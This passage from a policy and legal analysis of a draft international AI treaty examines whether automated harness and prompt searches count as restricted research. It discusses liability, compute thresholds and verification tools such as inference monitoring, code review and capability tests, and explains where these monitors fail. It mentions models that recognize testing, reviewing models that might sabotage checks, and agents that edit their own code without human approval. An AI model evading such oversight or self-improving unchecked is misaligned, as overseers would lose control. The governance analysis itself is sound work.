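The paper's version is harder to interpret. Its Article II contains the same definition, with the same exclusion of prompting, but its Article VIII never uses the defined term. Its example about training methods also does not cover a frozen model. However, the examples follow a general rule against research that would materially advance toward superintelligence, and the word "includes" implies that other kinds of research can violate that rule. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues add that the prohibition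 would need to cover advances in the algorithms used at inference. A harness that controls when to search again, retry or take a vote is an inference algorithm in the ordinary sense.

A company's lawyer would answer that commentary is not treaty text, and that the definition shows the drafters meant to leave prompts unrestricted. The regulator seems to have the better argument, since the general rule and the commentary both concern gains in capability from any source. But a rule that may carry prison sentences should not depend on a disputed reading of the text.

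The line between a prompt and a parameter is also not sharp. When an engineer tunes a prompt's numerical vectors instead of its words, the model's weights stay the same, so the website's exclusion seems to apply. But the draft defines parameters as specifications of how information moves through a neural network, and tuned vectors arguably fit that description.

Neither version defines "research". Both list "improvements" as a kind of research, which confuses an activity with its result. This hardly matters for a human team, because people usually know what they are trying to improve. An automated search starts with a program, some tasks and a scorer, and produces an improvement only at the end, if at all. The paper's Article VIII restricts research that "would" materially advance toward superintelligence, while its commentary refers to research that "might" increase capabilities. The "would"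 standard allows a search that usually finds nothing important to start, while the "might" standard restricts almost any search on a general-purpose agent.

### Four cases

The table applies both versions to four searches.

| Search | Paper | Website |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital tunes prompts that assign diagnosis codes | Permitted | Outside the rule |
| A program finds a general coding harness for a frozen model | Restricted if the advance is material | Outside the rule, unless the harness produces training data |
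| An agent rewrites its own improvement procedure | Restricted if the advance is material | Probably outside the rule |
| A program finds a faster training kernel | Outside the rule unless the saving is dramatic | Probably restricted, even if the saving is small |

Both versions would allow the hospital to run GEPA overnight on a rented model, using 500 old patient records with codes that its clerks have checked. The paper's version permits and encourages work on specific applications, including medical diagnostics. The website version has no such exemption, but it doesn't restrict this search, which changes only prompts. The difference would matter if the hospital fine-tuned the model and its search found a better fine-tuning method. The website version could restrict that method as an improvement in post-training, despite its medical purpose.

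The paper's exemption for specific applications is hard to apply to the coding harness. A company could describe programming as a specific application, like the industrial automation that the draft exempts. But AI developers now use coding agents for much of their own research, and the exemption doesn't cover work that advances general abilities. The draft also doesn't specify how large an advance must be to count as material. No sensible regulator would act on the 1.7-point lead of Lee and colleagues' command-line harness. A regulator could reasonably act on a 20-point gain across many kinds of unseen tasks, but someone would have to test the harness on those tasks to detect it.

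Zhou's self-editing agent shows the weakness of judging research by its effect. The agent got better at text-based games, which is little or no advance toward superintelligence, but the same program might be far more dangerous if its owner gave it AI research tasks instead. Even then, each edit might look minor to an official reviewing it, because most of the benefit of a better improvement procedure comes from later edits.

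The website version might still restrict this agent under another category, research into AI paradigms "beyond machine learning", which applies regardless of the size of the effect. Scher and colleagues give "fast genetic algorithms" as an example of such a paradigm. The Darwin Gödel Machine also evolves a population of programs, so an official could put it in the same category. But GEPA evolves prompts in much the same way, so this reading would also restrict the hospital's prompt search. Most people would classify both systems as machine learning because a language model writes the new programs and prompts.

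The results for the training kernel are the opposite of those for the coding harness. AlphaEvolve's kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which is not a dramatic saving, so the paper's version does not cover it. The website version requires only an improvement in efficiency, and its definition includes parallelism strategies and "other training methods", which probably covers a kernel.

So the website version would restrict a method that cuts training time by 1% but not a harness that makes a frozen model far more capable. This is hard to justify if the aim is to stop AI from becoming more capable. The best defence is that an inspector can tell whether a method changes a model's parameters, but has no quick way to tell whether a harness is powerful.

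Both versions of the treaty let officials change what is restricted. The head of the treaty's technical body could immediately restrict a newly discovered kind of harness if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. In the website version, approval takes a majority of the 15-member council. In the paper's version, the council starts with only the United States and China, and both must agree.

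This power is useful only if someone notices the harness. The website version provides for tests of models from declared training runs, and the results can lead officials to revise Article VIII. But a new harness around an existing model involves no training run, so it would not prompt a test.

### Who is responsible for a search

Under both versions of the treaty, a state may not conduct prohibited research and must prohibit and prevent it by "any entity within its jurisdiction". Neither version defines "entity", but the word most naturally means a person, company or public body. The computer program that runs a search has no legal personality, so the entity would be its operator.

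This duty applies regardless of who had the idea. If a company's search produces prohibited work, the state has failed to prevent it, even if none of the company's employees thought of the result. Holding the operator responsible is also sensible, because it chose the tasks and the scorer, wrote the proposer's instructions, paid for the computing and kept the winning code.

States must also not assist prohibited research, for example by funding it, hosting it or supplying chips for it. Scher and colleagues explain that this rule is meant for work split between countries, such as when a company in one country has an employee in another who operates chips in a third. If an AI agent replaced the employee, the states where the company and the chips are located would still have their duties. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article about agents that would obey treaties, discusses the separate legal question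 of state responsibility for AI agents.

The draft leaves penalties for companies and individuals to national laws, which each state must pass. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that these penalties could include prison. Scher informally estimates that criminalization would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. But a penalty deters only people who realize that it might apply to them, and an engineer who starts a search for better diagnosis codes has no reason to think about superintelligence.

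The main objection to holding operators responsible is that they may neither intend nor understand the result. Serious crimes usually require intent or at least recklessness, and the hospital's engineer would have neither. The engineer might not recognize the result afterwards either, just as nobody could have told how well Promptbreeder's "SOLUTION" prompt worked by reading it. A state could fine organizations without having to prove intent, as some safety and environmental laws allow. That seems fair for a large AI developer but harsh for a hospital, and it would not justify sending anyone to prison.

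An operator could also argue that it had no way to foresee the result. This argument is good for one search but gets weaker as the number of searches grows. Suppose a developer runs 200 searches a year on a general-purpose agent, and each has a 1% chance of finding a material advance. If the searches are independent, the chance of at least one such advance in a year is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

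The developer can't tell which search will succeed, but it can easily foresee that one probably will. The hospital runs one narrow search and can truthfully say it didn't expect that search to succeed. The paper's version could treat the developer and the hospital differently by classifying broad searches on general-purpose agents as controlled research, which states must monitor. The developer would then need to make its work available for review before anyone knew what it would find.

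The hardest objection is that a search might be lawful when an engineer starts it and produce prohibited work hours later. The paper's exemption for specific applications has this problem, because research qualifies only if it focuses on an application and does not advance general abilities. Suppose the council's search for a better planning assistant finds a way of managing memory that makes almost any agent much more capable. Although the council focused on planning questions throughout, it would lose the exemption because of what the program found. It would be unfair to punish the council for starting the search, and more reasonable to require the council to report the discovery and stop using it after learning what the program had found.

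### Discoveries made by accident

The draft already contains part of such a rule. Article IX, paragraph 1(c), tasks an agency in each country with setting up secure ways to report and contain "inadvertent discoveries" that meet the conditions for restricted research. The agency would share the reports with the treaty's Research Controls division, which decides what counts as restricted. *Article IX* on the website has the same provision. Scher and colleagues mention two possible models: the US Department of Energy's incident reporting system and the government's instructions for handling classified information that gets onto the wrong computer.

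This provision suits automated searches better than any other in the draft because it does not depend on what anyone intended. But it requires the state to build a reporting system without clearly requiring discoverers to use it, and it sets no deadline. It also gives no immunity to people who report, while the preceding paragraph requires states to penalize restricted research. A company's lawyers might well advise it to delete the harness and not report the discovery. The draft protects whistleblowers who report violations or other dangerous activities, but it is unclear whether this covers people who report their own discoveries. Immunity for prompt reports would remove much of the reason to hide discoveries.

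"Inadvertent" also needs a definition. Every harness search is a deliberate attempt to find an improvement, so an improvement can be inadvertent only if it is larger or more general than the operator expected. The hospital could make that claim, but the developer that runs 200 searches a year could not.

Containing a discovery made by a search may be harder than containing one made by a person, because the search program could make the discovery again. The roughly 80 lines of code that Lee and colleagues' command-line search added would fit in an email. Deleting those lines would not be enough, because the archive also holds earlier versions of the harness and the records of their runs, which could help another search reach the same design quickly. Anyone else with the same proposer and similar tasks might also find the design independently.

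The main legal precedent for this approach is the "born secret" doctrine. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, unless officials decide to release it. Scher and colleagues point out that private citizens can create such information by accident. Because secrecy doesn't depend on the author, a similar rule for AI could cover a harness that no person designed.

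The comparison is weaker on what the rule should cover. A physicist can usually recognize a bomb design by its subject, but a powerful harness may look like any other Python file until someone tests it. If the rule made all harness code secret, it would cover the council's planning assistant. If it covered only powerful harnesses, many owners would not know that it applied to them.

It is also unclear whether the doctrine is constitutional in the United States. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case as moot before the Supreme Court could rule on it.

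Scher and colleagues also cite the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which may be a better model. It lets US agencies issue a secrecy order on a patent application, which bars the inventor from disclosing the invention and sometimes from using it. The restriction begins with an official notice, so nobody breaks it without knowing. But the system depends on inventors applying for patents, and the owner of a harness has no similar reason to show it to the government.

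### Whether elicitation should count

Even if Article VIII can apply to harnesses, an operator could argue that its harness only elicited abilities the model already had, as Kim and colleagues' harness mostly did on criminal charges. If making a model more reliable does not count as an advance, the rule would not cover most harness searches.

There are good arguments for this view. Officials who allow a model under a treaty have already accepted whatever it can do on its best attempts, and they should have tested it in a good harness first. If every gain in reliability were an advance, the rule could cover the council's date filter or a clearer instruction to a chatbot. The phrase "model capabilities", which both versions use, also fits this view, since a harness does not change the model.

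The main argument on the other side is that reliability determines which long tasks an agent can finish. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the agent must get all of them right, and its errors are independent. With a 90% success rate on each step, it finishes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If a harness raises the rate to 99%, it finishes 37% of the time:

$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003, \qquad 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

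The agent could already do every step, so this is pure elicitation if each step is measured separately. But it would almost certainly count as expansion if the whole task is measured, because the original agent would have failed all 64 attempts in a test like Kim and colleagues'. Real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the true difference would usually be smaller.

An agent that tried to destroy humanity and failed would probably not get 63 more attempts, so for the worst outcomes, an agent's success rate on a single attempt matters more than whether it would eventually succeed.

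Elicitation should therefore count when the gain is large. The distinction itself makes a poor legal test because the answer changes with the length of the task. A better test would measure how often the whole system completes long and varied tasks that the search did not use. Officials could compare the result with that of the best public harness on the day the treaty took effect. If that date moved, ten improvements, each just below the limit, could add up to a large one without breaking the rule. Such tests would be expensive, and officials would have to keep the tasks secret so that nobody could optimize for them.

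### Laws that count training compute

Existing laws on advanced AI models rely heavily on training compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers the model a poor target for regulation because the capabilities and risks of AI systems increasingly come from their scaffolding and the computing power used to run them, as well as from the model itself. The European Union's AI Act illustrates the extent of this problem but leaves some room to address it.

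The Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its provider must assess and reduce that risk.

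A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too, if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission usually judges this by whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A powerful harness might change a model's capabilities significantly without meeting that test, because a search that leaves the weights alone uses no training compute in the ordinary sense. Training the model on the harness's successes would also fall far short. The earlier example of 10,000 correct rollouts took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, and a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP is about 80,000 times as much.

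A court could still treat a harness as a modification, because the Commission calls this test indicative and its guidelines are not binding, but that seems unlikely. The Commission justifies the test by the extra data that a modification requires, and suggests that control of the weights may help determine who made the modification. The more natural reading is that someone who writes a harness is building an AI system around a model, and the Act has separate rules for AI systems. The hospital would have to check those rules, but its new prompts would not make it the provider of a model.

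The developer of a model that poses a systemic risk, by contrast, must keep assessing that risk throughout the model's life, including during any later development. In a footnote, the European Commission mentions "other post-training enhancements" alongside fine-tuning. It does not define the phrase, but Davidson and colleagues use it for scaffolds and prompting methods as well. A developer that finds a much better harness for its own model should therefore probably include it in the risk assessment, but a customer who finds the same harness would not have to. If the customer's results showed that a model trained with less than $10^{25}$ FLOP was as capable as the most advanced ones, the Commission could designate it as a model with systemic risk. The new duties would then fall on the model's provider, not the customer.

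California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting those used for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. A harness search could add to the total only if rewriting the code around a model counts as modifying the model. Even then, the search of $8 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP described earlier would add less than a millionth of the threshold. The law also requires developers to publish a report when they release a substantially modified version of a covered model, and it is debatable whether a new harness alone would count as a substantial modification. New York's RAISE Act, which has not yet taken effect, also defines the models it covers by training compute, so a better harness would not bring a smaller model under it.

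## Detecting and preventing automated searches

Even if Article VIII clearly covered powerful harnesses, officials would have to find out who was searching for them. Most of the methods in Article IX for doing this depend on knowing who the researchers are. Each country would have an agency that keeps in contact with people and organizations working close to restricted topics. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China interview these researchers, monitor their employment and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds monitoring of the researchers' whereabouts. One precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which dates from 1994 and aimed to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

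Scher's later paper on verification goes well beyond Article IX and lists 28 possible measures. Scher presents it as early work and takes no position on which research a treaty should restrict. The paper groups the measures by target: eight for covert projects, 12 for organizations that declare themselves to inspectors, five for declared chips, and three for stopping the spread of dangerous models and methods. The table sorts them by what an inspector would observe, although a few could go in more than one row.

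| What inspectors observe | Number | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9 | Whistleblowers, interviews, lie detection, sting operations, orders from leaders to comply, training for researchers, signed statements from employees, monitoring software on work devices, controlled workplaces |
| Organizations | 9 | Intelligence on known targets, intelligence to find unknown ones, search warrants, resident auditors, code review, registration of research plans, review before publication, record-keeping, security for existing algorithms and data |
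| Chips and the work they do | 7 | Checks on chip design tools, checks on chip factories, general monitoring of chip use, monitoring of inference content, review of training methods, review of training data, lists of approved models |
| Models | 3 | Tests for unexplained capability gains, limits on developing models that can do AI research, limits on spreading such models |

### People who know about a search

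Monitoring people is practical only if there are few of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, which is far too many to interview. Running a harness search takes some programming skill and access to a good model, but the proposer writes the candidates, so probably millions of people could run one.

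Inspectors would also need to ask different questions in interviews. An engineer who left a search running overnight could truthfully say they had no new ideas about AI all year, but they would know which searches they had started, on which tasks, and what the scores were. An interview can therefore reveal that a search took place, though the engineer may not know whether the result matters.

Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a project. If each of $n$ people independently reports it with probability $p$, the chance of at least one report is

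$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 2%, a project with 200 staff has a 98% chance of exposure, while one with five staff has a 10% chance. The true figures would differ because colleagues influence one another, but automation reduces the number of possible witnesses. Larger rewards for whistleblowers could partly offset this by raising $p$. If $p$ rose to 20%, the chance for five staff would be 67%. Scher bases the idea on a US programme for reporting financial misconduct, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than \$2 billion since 2010.

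Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty takes effect. Most AI research now needs both human experts and chips. Once models are good enough, it will need only chips. AI systems are also easy to copy and much harder to find than people.

### Monitoring AI systems instead

Scher points out that automation also has an advantage for inspectors, because closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. A language model has no speech rights of its own, but Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers academic AI research in the United States, and probably commercial research too. A rule that made research secret would be a "classic prior restraint", meaning that the government stops speech before it happens. Courts presume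 that such restraints are unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

A government could therefore probably require a company to record everything its research agents write, but would have more trouble requiring the same of the company's scientists. The agents' record would also be more complete, because their prompts, outputs and tool calls all pass through software that can log them, while a scientist can work out an idea without writing it down. An agent's written reasoning may not faithfully reflect how it reached an answer, but the log would still show what the agent did.

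The advantage shrinks when the AI system is working for someone outside the company. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to create. They also consider the legal status of AI software unsettled, so a harness might count as speech if a person published it. Even without a speech claim, the logs contain other people's private matters, such as residents' complaints about their neighbours in the planning assistant's logs. The argument for monitoring AI is therefore strongest for research agents inside a declared AI company and much weaker for a service that the public uses.

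### Code review and records

Scher proposes that an AI system screen all code, experiment logs and research documents at a declared organization and report only what is relevant to compliance, so that human inspectors don't have to see trade secrets. An automated search produces unusually good material for this screening. *MoMHa* (2026) describes a version of Meta-Harness in which every evaluation saves the harness's source code, its score on each example and a record of each model call, along with the model, the parent harness and the time. The search keeps these files so the proposer can learn from them, but inspectors could also read them.

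The saved scores partly solve the problem that a powerful harness can look like any other Python file. A reviewer who cannot tell what 80 lines of code will do can still see how much the code raised scores on the search tasks, but would have to judge whether the gain would carry over to other tasks. Scher adds that inspectors would need proof that the right review took place every time, and confidence that the reviewing model was competent and was not sabotaging the check.

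Scher also proposes that researchers register their plans in advance, but warns that the effects of research are hard to predict. Nobody can describe the result of an automated search beforehand, but the engineer can still register the model, tasks, scorer and budget. That information would let officials treat a broad search on a general-purpose agent as controlled research from the start. Registration would not catch organizations that never declare themselves, or the council, which nobody would think of as high-risk.

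### Monitoring what models are asked to do

Inference monitoring applies automated classifiers to prompts, tool calls and outputs. Many AI companies already use it to catch prohibited uses of their models. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to add AI research to the prohibited uses, but hard to prove to outside inspectors that the monitoring was comprehensive.

Most of the text in a harness search looks like ordinary use. If the council searched for a better planning assistant, most of the text reaching the classifier would be questions about fences and listed buildings. The text that reveals the search comes from the proposer, which reads the failures and rewrites the harness. This can be a small part of the total. The searches by Agrawal and colleagues made fewer than 100 calls to the proposer for thousands of rollouts. The proposer's work also resembles normal software engineering, since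 companies routinely use coding agents to improve their AI products.

False alarms are likely to be a serious problem. Suppose that 100 out of a million coding sessions belong to restricted searches, and that a classifier flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag 95 restricted sessions and about 10,000 others, so roughly 99% of its alarms would be false. Information about the customer would improve these odds, since an alarm about a large AI developer deserves more attention than one about a hospital.

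Much of the basic technology is already in use. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms for governing inference and finds that 15 have a commercial basis. The four providers in the study, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, all count the tokens in each request and can trace requests to an account. But a token count does not show what the tokens were for. For example, 600 million tokens could come from a harness search or from a chatbot answering 120,000 questions at 5,000 tokens each.

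Ansari rates whether the technology exists, not whether it would withstand determined opposition. None of the 20 mechanisms was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the models itself. Ansari also notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy more directly than monitoring training runs does.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method for proving that a cluster ran no undeclared work. The method does not determine whether the declared work was allowed, although its records could help inspectors decide. An operator might truthfully declare a harness search as inference on an existing model, and inspectors would still have to judge whether it was restricted. These checks also work only on chips that inspectors know about. Inference needs relatively few chips, so Scher thinks that monitoring would give high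 confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster.

### Lists of approved models

Another option is to let declared chips run only approved models. The methods for checking this are improving. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents proofs that take milliseconds instead of minutes and let a customer detect whether a server used a model that behaves substantially differently from the intended one. But this check would not detect a harness search on an approved model, because the search leaves the model unchanged.

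A list could also include prompts. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service with a public policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. This suits a grant programme with one fixed prompt. If it were a general rule, the hospital from the earlier example would need approval every time it reworded an instruction for assigning diagnosis codes. The rule would also not cover the rest of the harness, which is ordinary software around the model.

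A list would do more to prevent searches if it excluded models that are good enough to act as proposers. Scher suggests that a treaty could also stop developers from training such models. For example, it could limit code to 5% of the training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. This would address the cause more directly than the other measures, because harness search depends on capable coding agents. It would also make models less useful, since writing code is one of the most useful things they do. And a low score would not prove that a model couldn't act as a proposer, because nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model could do with further training or a better harness.

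### Tests for unexplained gains

Under a working treaty, capabilities should stay roughly level. If a model gets noticeably better, somebody may have made a prohibited advance, so Scher proposes that outside evaluators test models for unexplained gains. This is the only one of the 28 measures that directly tests for the result of a search, and it does not require knowing who or what had the idea.

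It works only if the evaluators test the whole system as its operator runs it. A council that found a much better harness would still be renting the same model, so evaluators who tested that model in their own standard harness would measure no change. They would also have to test the model in a fixed harness to find out where any gain came from. A company with hundreds of products would require a lot of testing.

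A higher score can also be misleading. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) shows that a harness can exploit the way a benchmark presents its tasks, and that testing it on new tasks from the same benchmark will not expose this. For example, in one set of US Treasury documents, 95% of the statements that give units, such as "in millions", come right before a table. A harness that always looks for the units just above the table will do well on every question about those documents but may fail on documents with another layout.

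To find such shortcuts, Zhu and colleagues use a second coding agent that changes how tasks are presented without changing the tasks or their answers. On 21 software tasks, one optimized harness had gained 8.6 percentage points over the original. When the second agent changed the format of the bug reports and the order of fields in the tool output, the gain fell to 3.8 points. A harness from their own method, which penalizes reliance on shortcuts, gained 11.4 points before the changes and 10.5 after. Judging by the percentages, each test had 105 runs, so the drop from 8.6 to 3.8 is a net change of five runs, which is weak evidence about these two harnesses. Regulators could still use the technique to check a gain before treating it as an advance.

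Scher is cautious about these tests for other reasons. Evaluators need access to the model, so they cannot test one that is entirely secret. Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Researchers also cannot predict well how much a given change in training should improve a model, so an unexplained gain would justify an investigation but not prove a violation.

### The compute a search uses

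The amount of compute gives inspectors little help. At two operations per parameter per token, as before, a search that processes $T$ tokens with a model that has $N$ active parameters (those it uses for any one token) takes a total of

$$F \approx 2NT$$

The table applies this to two searches. The prompt search has 6,000 rollouts of 5,000 tokens each, similar to the larger runs by Agrawal and colleagues. The harness search uses 600 million tokens. Zhu and colleagues measured 224 million tokens for a search with Meta-Harness and 574 million for one with a method called HarnessEvolve.

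| | Prompt search | Harness search |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 8 billion | 100 billion |
| Tokens | 30 million | 600 million |
| FLOP | $4.8 \times 10^{17}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Share of $10^{22}$ FLOP | 1/21,000 | 1/83 |
| Time on 16 H100s, at the draft's assumed speed | 30 seconds | 2 hours |

These are rough estimates. They count every token as if the task model had processed it, but the proposer may be a much larger model of unpublished size. They leave out failed searches, trial runs, final tests and any training of the proposer. The formula also leaves out the work of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, which can be substantial when the input is very long. However, servers can reduce computation by storing and reusing their work on repeated text, and Zhu and colleagues count such text separately. Inference also tends to use chips less efficiently than assumed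 in the last row, so the work could take several times longer.

None of this is likely to change the conclusion. The harness search would reach the draft's monitoring threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP only if the estimate of its compute were 83 times too low. Even then, the threshold would not apply, because it counts only training compute.

### Whether new ideas must be tested at scale

Much research on training can also be done on small clusters. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each from the paper that introduced it. About half would have been possible with no more than 8 H100s. Capping total operations at the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, would also have allowed about half. The experiments for the original transformer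 took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, a third of the estimate for the harness search. A quarter of the innovations used almost no compute, although some of these needed many chips at once for a short time.

Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of 8 H100s. But Barnett's estimates may understate the compute that research needs, because they cover only published experiments and leave out failed attempts and later tests on larger models. Among innovations that used significant compute, the requirements were also rising by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued, the median requirement would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP by 2028, and compute caps would block more of the research. Barnett warns that a cap might instead push researchers towards ideas that need less compute to test.

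The main reply is that developers must follow small experiments with tests that use much more compute, which inspectors are more likely to notice. Scher cites industry researchers who say that many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the biggest compute savings grow with scale supports this reply. They attribute most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two such innovations, the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

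If that pattern is fundamental, researchers working in secret with a few chips can't make much progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version in which better algorithms improve AI only up to a limit set by the available training compute. But they also suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scales because the industry was building ever larger models. Under a cap, researchers would have strong reason to look for methods that work at small scales, and we don't know how many exist.

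The reply is much weaker for harnesses. A harness that helps a small model may not help a large one, so its developer needs to test it on the large model, but that test requires no training. Running 500 test tasks of 100,000 tokens each on a model with 100 billion active parameters would take about $10^{19}$ FLOP, less than a tenth of what the search itself used. Lee and colleagues score every candidate by running it, so if the search uses the large model from the start, much of this testing is already done.

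Inspectors might still notice a harness later. If a company used it to serve millions of customers, inspectors could test its product for unexplained gains. If a developer trained a new model on the harness's successful rollouts, they could review that training. Scher considers such reviews especially valuable because they could stop a covert project from using large monitored clusters to exploit what it had found on a small one. But a review of training methods might find nothing new if only the data had improved, and methods for verifying training data need more research. Both checks also come after the search has succeeded, when the harness may already have been in use for months.

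### The case for acting early

Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. With current methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could prevent large-scale training by allowing only slow cables. A harness search would run normally over those cables, and inspectors would have no similar physical difference to distinguish it from everyday use of an agent.

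They propose stopping development before models can do such research. After that point, a treaty would need more invasive monitoring, because it would have to control inference too. They warn that delay would make this monitoring harder and more expensive, and perhaps impossible. Chips would also spread to more places, and governments might build secret data centres.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, reaches a related conclusion by modeling two rival countries that agree to pause. Cooperation is possible as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. As computing power grows, a secret project can reach the paused frontier sooner, leaving the other country less time to respond. In one example, meant as an illustration rather than a forecast, cooperation lasts until month 18.9, and halving the cost of monitoring extends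 it to month 31.8. The same reasoning would apply if better harnesses helped a secret project catch up, and monitoring a large share of the world's inference would presumably raise costs too.

The period before AI models could search for better harnesses has probably passed. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the creation of superintelligence through inference. That may still be true of superintelligence, but by early 2026 Lee and colleagues were using a commercial coding agent to find better harnesses. A treaty could stop developers from training models that are better at proposing harnesses, but withdrawing existing models would be much harder. The draft treaty accepts that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using models whose weights are already public.

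## Rules aimed at automated research itself

Since existing models can already search for better harnesses, governments could regulate automated research itself instead of the people who do it. The treaty text on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies forbids states to develop superintelligence "by any means", which presumably includes automated research, but it relies on its research restrictions to cover the earlier steps. Other proposals target the automation directly. The table applies five kinds of rule to two earlier cases: the hospital that tunes its diagnosis-code prompts, here with DSPy, and a large developer that searches for a better general-purpose coding harness.

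| Rule | Trigger | Who must comply | Hospital's search | Developer's search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or approval requirement | An AI system improves AI | Frontier developers, under national law | Restricted on some readings | Restricted, unless one person's approval is enough |
| Threshold on pace or autonomy | AI speeds up research by a set factor, or can do researchers' work | The developer that adopts the threshold | Outside the rule | Counts only through its effect on total progress |
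| Conditional pacing | Automated research passes a risk level set in advance | Frontier AI companies | Encouraged | Unclear |
| Measurement and reporting | A regular deadline or an incident | Frontier AI companies | Outside the rule | Disappears into company totals |
| Refusal by the AI system | An agent recognizes that an action would breach a treaty | The state that deploys the agent | Permitted | Refused, if the agent recognizes the breach |

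### Bans on AI that improves AI

The best-known wording comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior scientists from China and elsewhere. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, states as its first red line that an AI system must not "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The red line also covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

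An ordinary DSPy run comes close to this description. If the hospital uses one model both to assign the codes and to propose better prompts, the model is improving the system it runs in, and the finished pipeline is arguably a new, more capable system. But the hospital's engineer approved the run by starting it and assisted by supplying the patient records and the scorer, so the run is acceptable if one approval covers the whole search.

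The effect of a rule requiring approval for every change is less clear. Agrawal and colleagues' searches with GEPA made between 17 and 92 calls to the proposer, so the engineer would have to read up to 92 revised prompts. That would take a day at most, but reading a prompt reveals little about how well it will perform, so the engineer would probably approve them all. Requiring one approval after the final test and before anyone uses the winning prompt would be more useful, because the engineer could look at the test results. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a harder case. Its researchers approved the experiment, but the agents then edited their own code for about two weeks with no person assisting in each edit, so a strict reader of the rule would say that the system violated it.

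The words "be able to" cause a bigger problem, because a commercial coding agent is able to rewrite a harness whether or not anyone has approved the change. Read literally, the red line restricts the existence of capable agents more than it restricts any particular search. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account of the meeting from the research organization FAR.AI, describes it similarly, as a ban on developing systems that can improve autonomously.

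Under the Beijing statement, developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the line, for example through rigorous testing or mathematical proof. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* adds that frontier developers must demonstrate this to the authorities in their own country. This duty would fall on the company that rents the hospital its model, not on the hospital. The company would have to show that no customer could use the model for unapproved self-improvement, and nobody knows how to show that for a good coding model. The Beijing statement is, however, a short list of principles for governments to develop, not a statute.

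*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan to prevent the development of superintelligence for at least 20 years, includes the condition "No AIs improving AIs". As first described, the condition would bar AI from a major role in improving AI but allow minor help, such as correcting typos in a programmer's code. In a DSPy run, the model writes all the new instructions, which is more than minor help. One critic argued that the line between major and minor was too vague, and that the rule would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. The plan's authors replied that it covers only "found systems", meaning AI systems "found via mathematical optimization", and does not cover code written by people. The critic answered that this still includes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system, since gradient descent found their weights.

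It is also unclear how the definition applies to the hospital. If the found system is the model, the rule allows the run, because DSPy leaves the model unchanged. If the found system is the whole pipeline, the rule forbids the run, because it uses one found system to improve another. The prompt might also qualify as found, since MIPRO chooses its instructions with a statistical optimizer. "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" could then be restricted if MIPRO selected it but exempt if an engineer thought of it, even though its effect would be the same.

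Supporters of a ban could reply that most laws have unclear boundaries and that regulators can exempt small users. This is a reasonable answer for a hospital, which a size limit would exclude, but it does not help much with large developers. Their engineers use AI all day to write ordinary software, and much of that software eventually helps to train or run models. To avoid stopping this routine work, a ban would need some other way to identify dangerous work.

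### Thresholds on pace and autonomy

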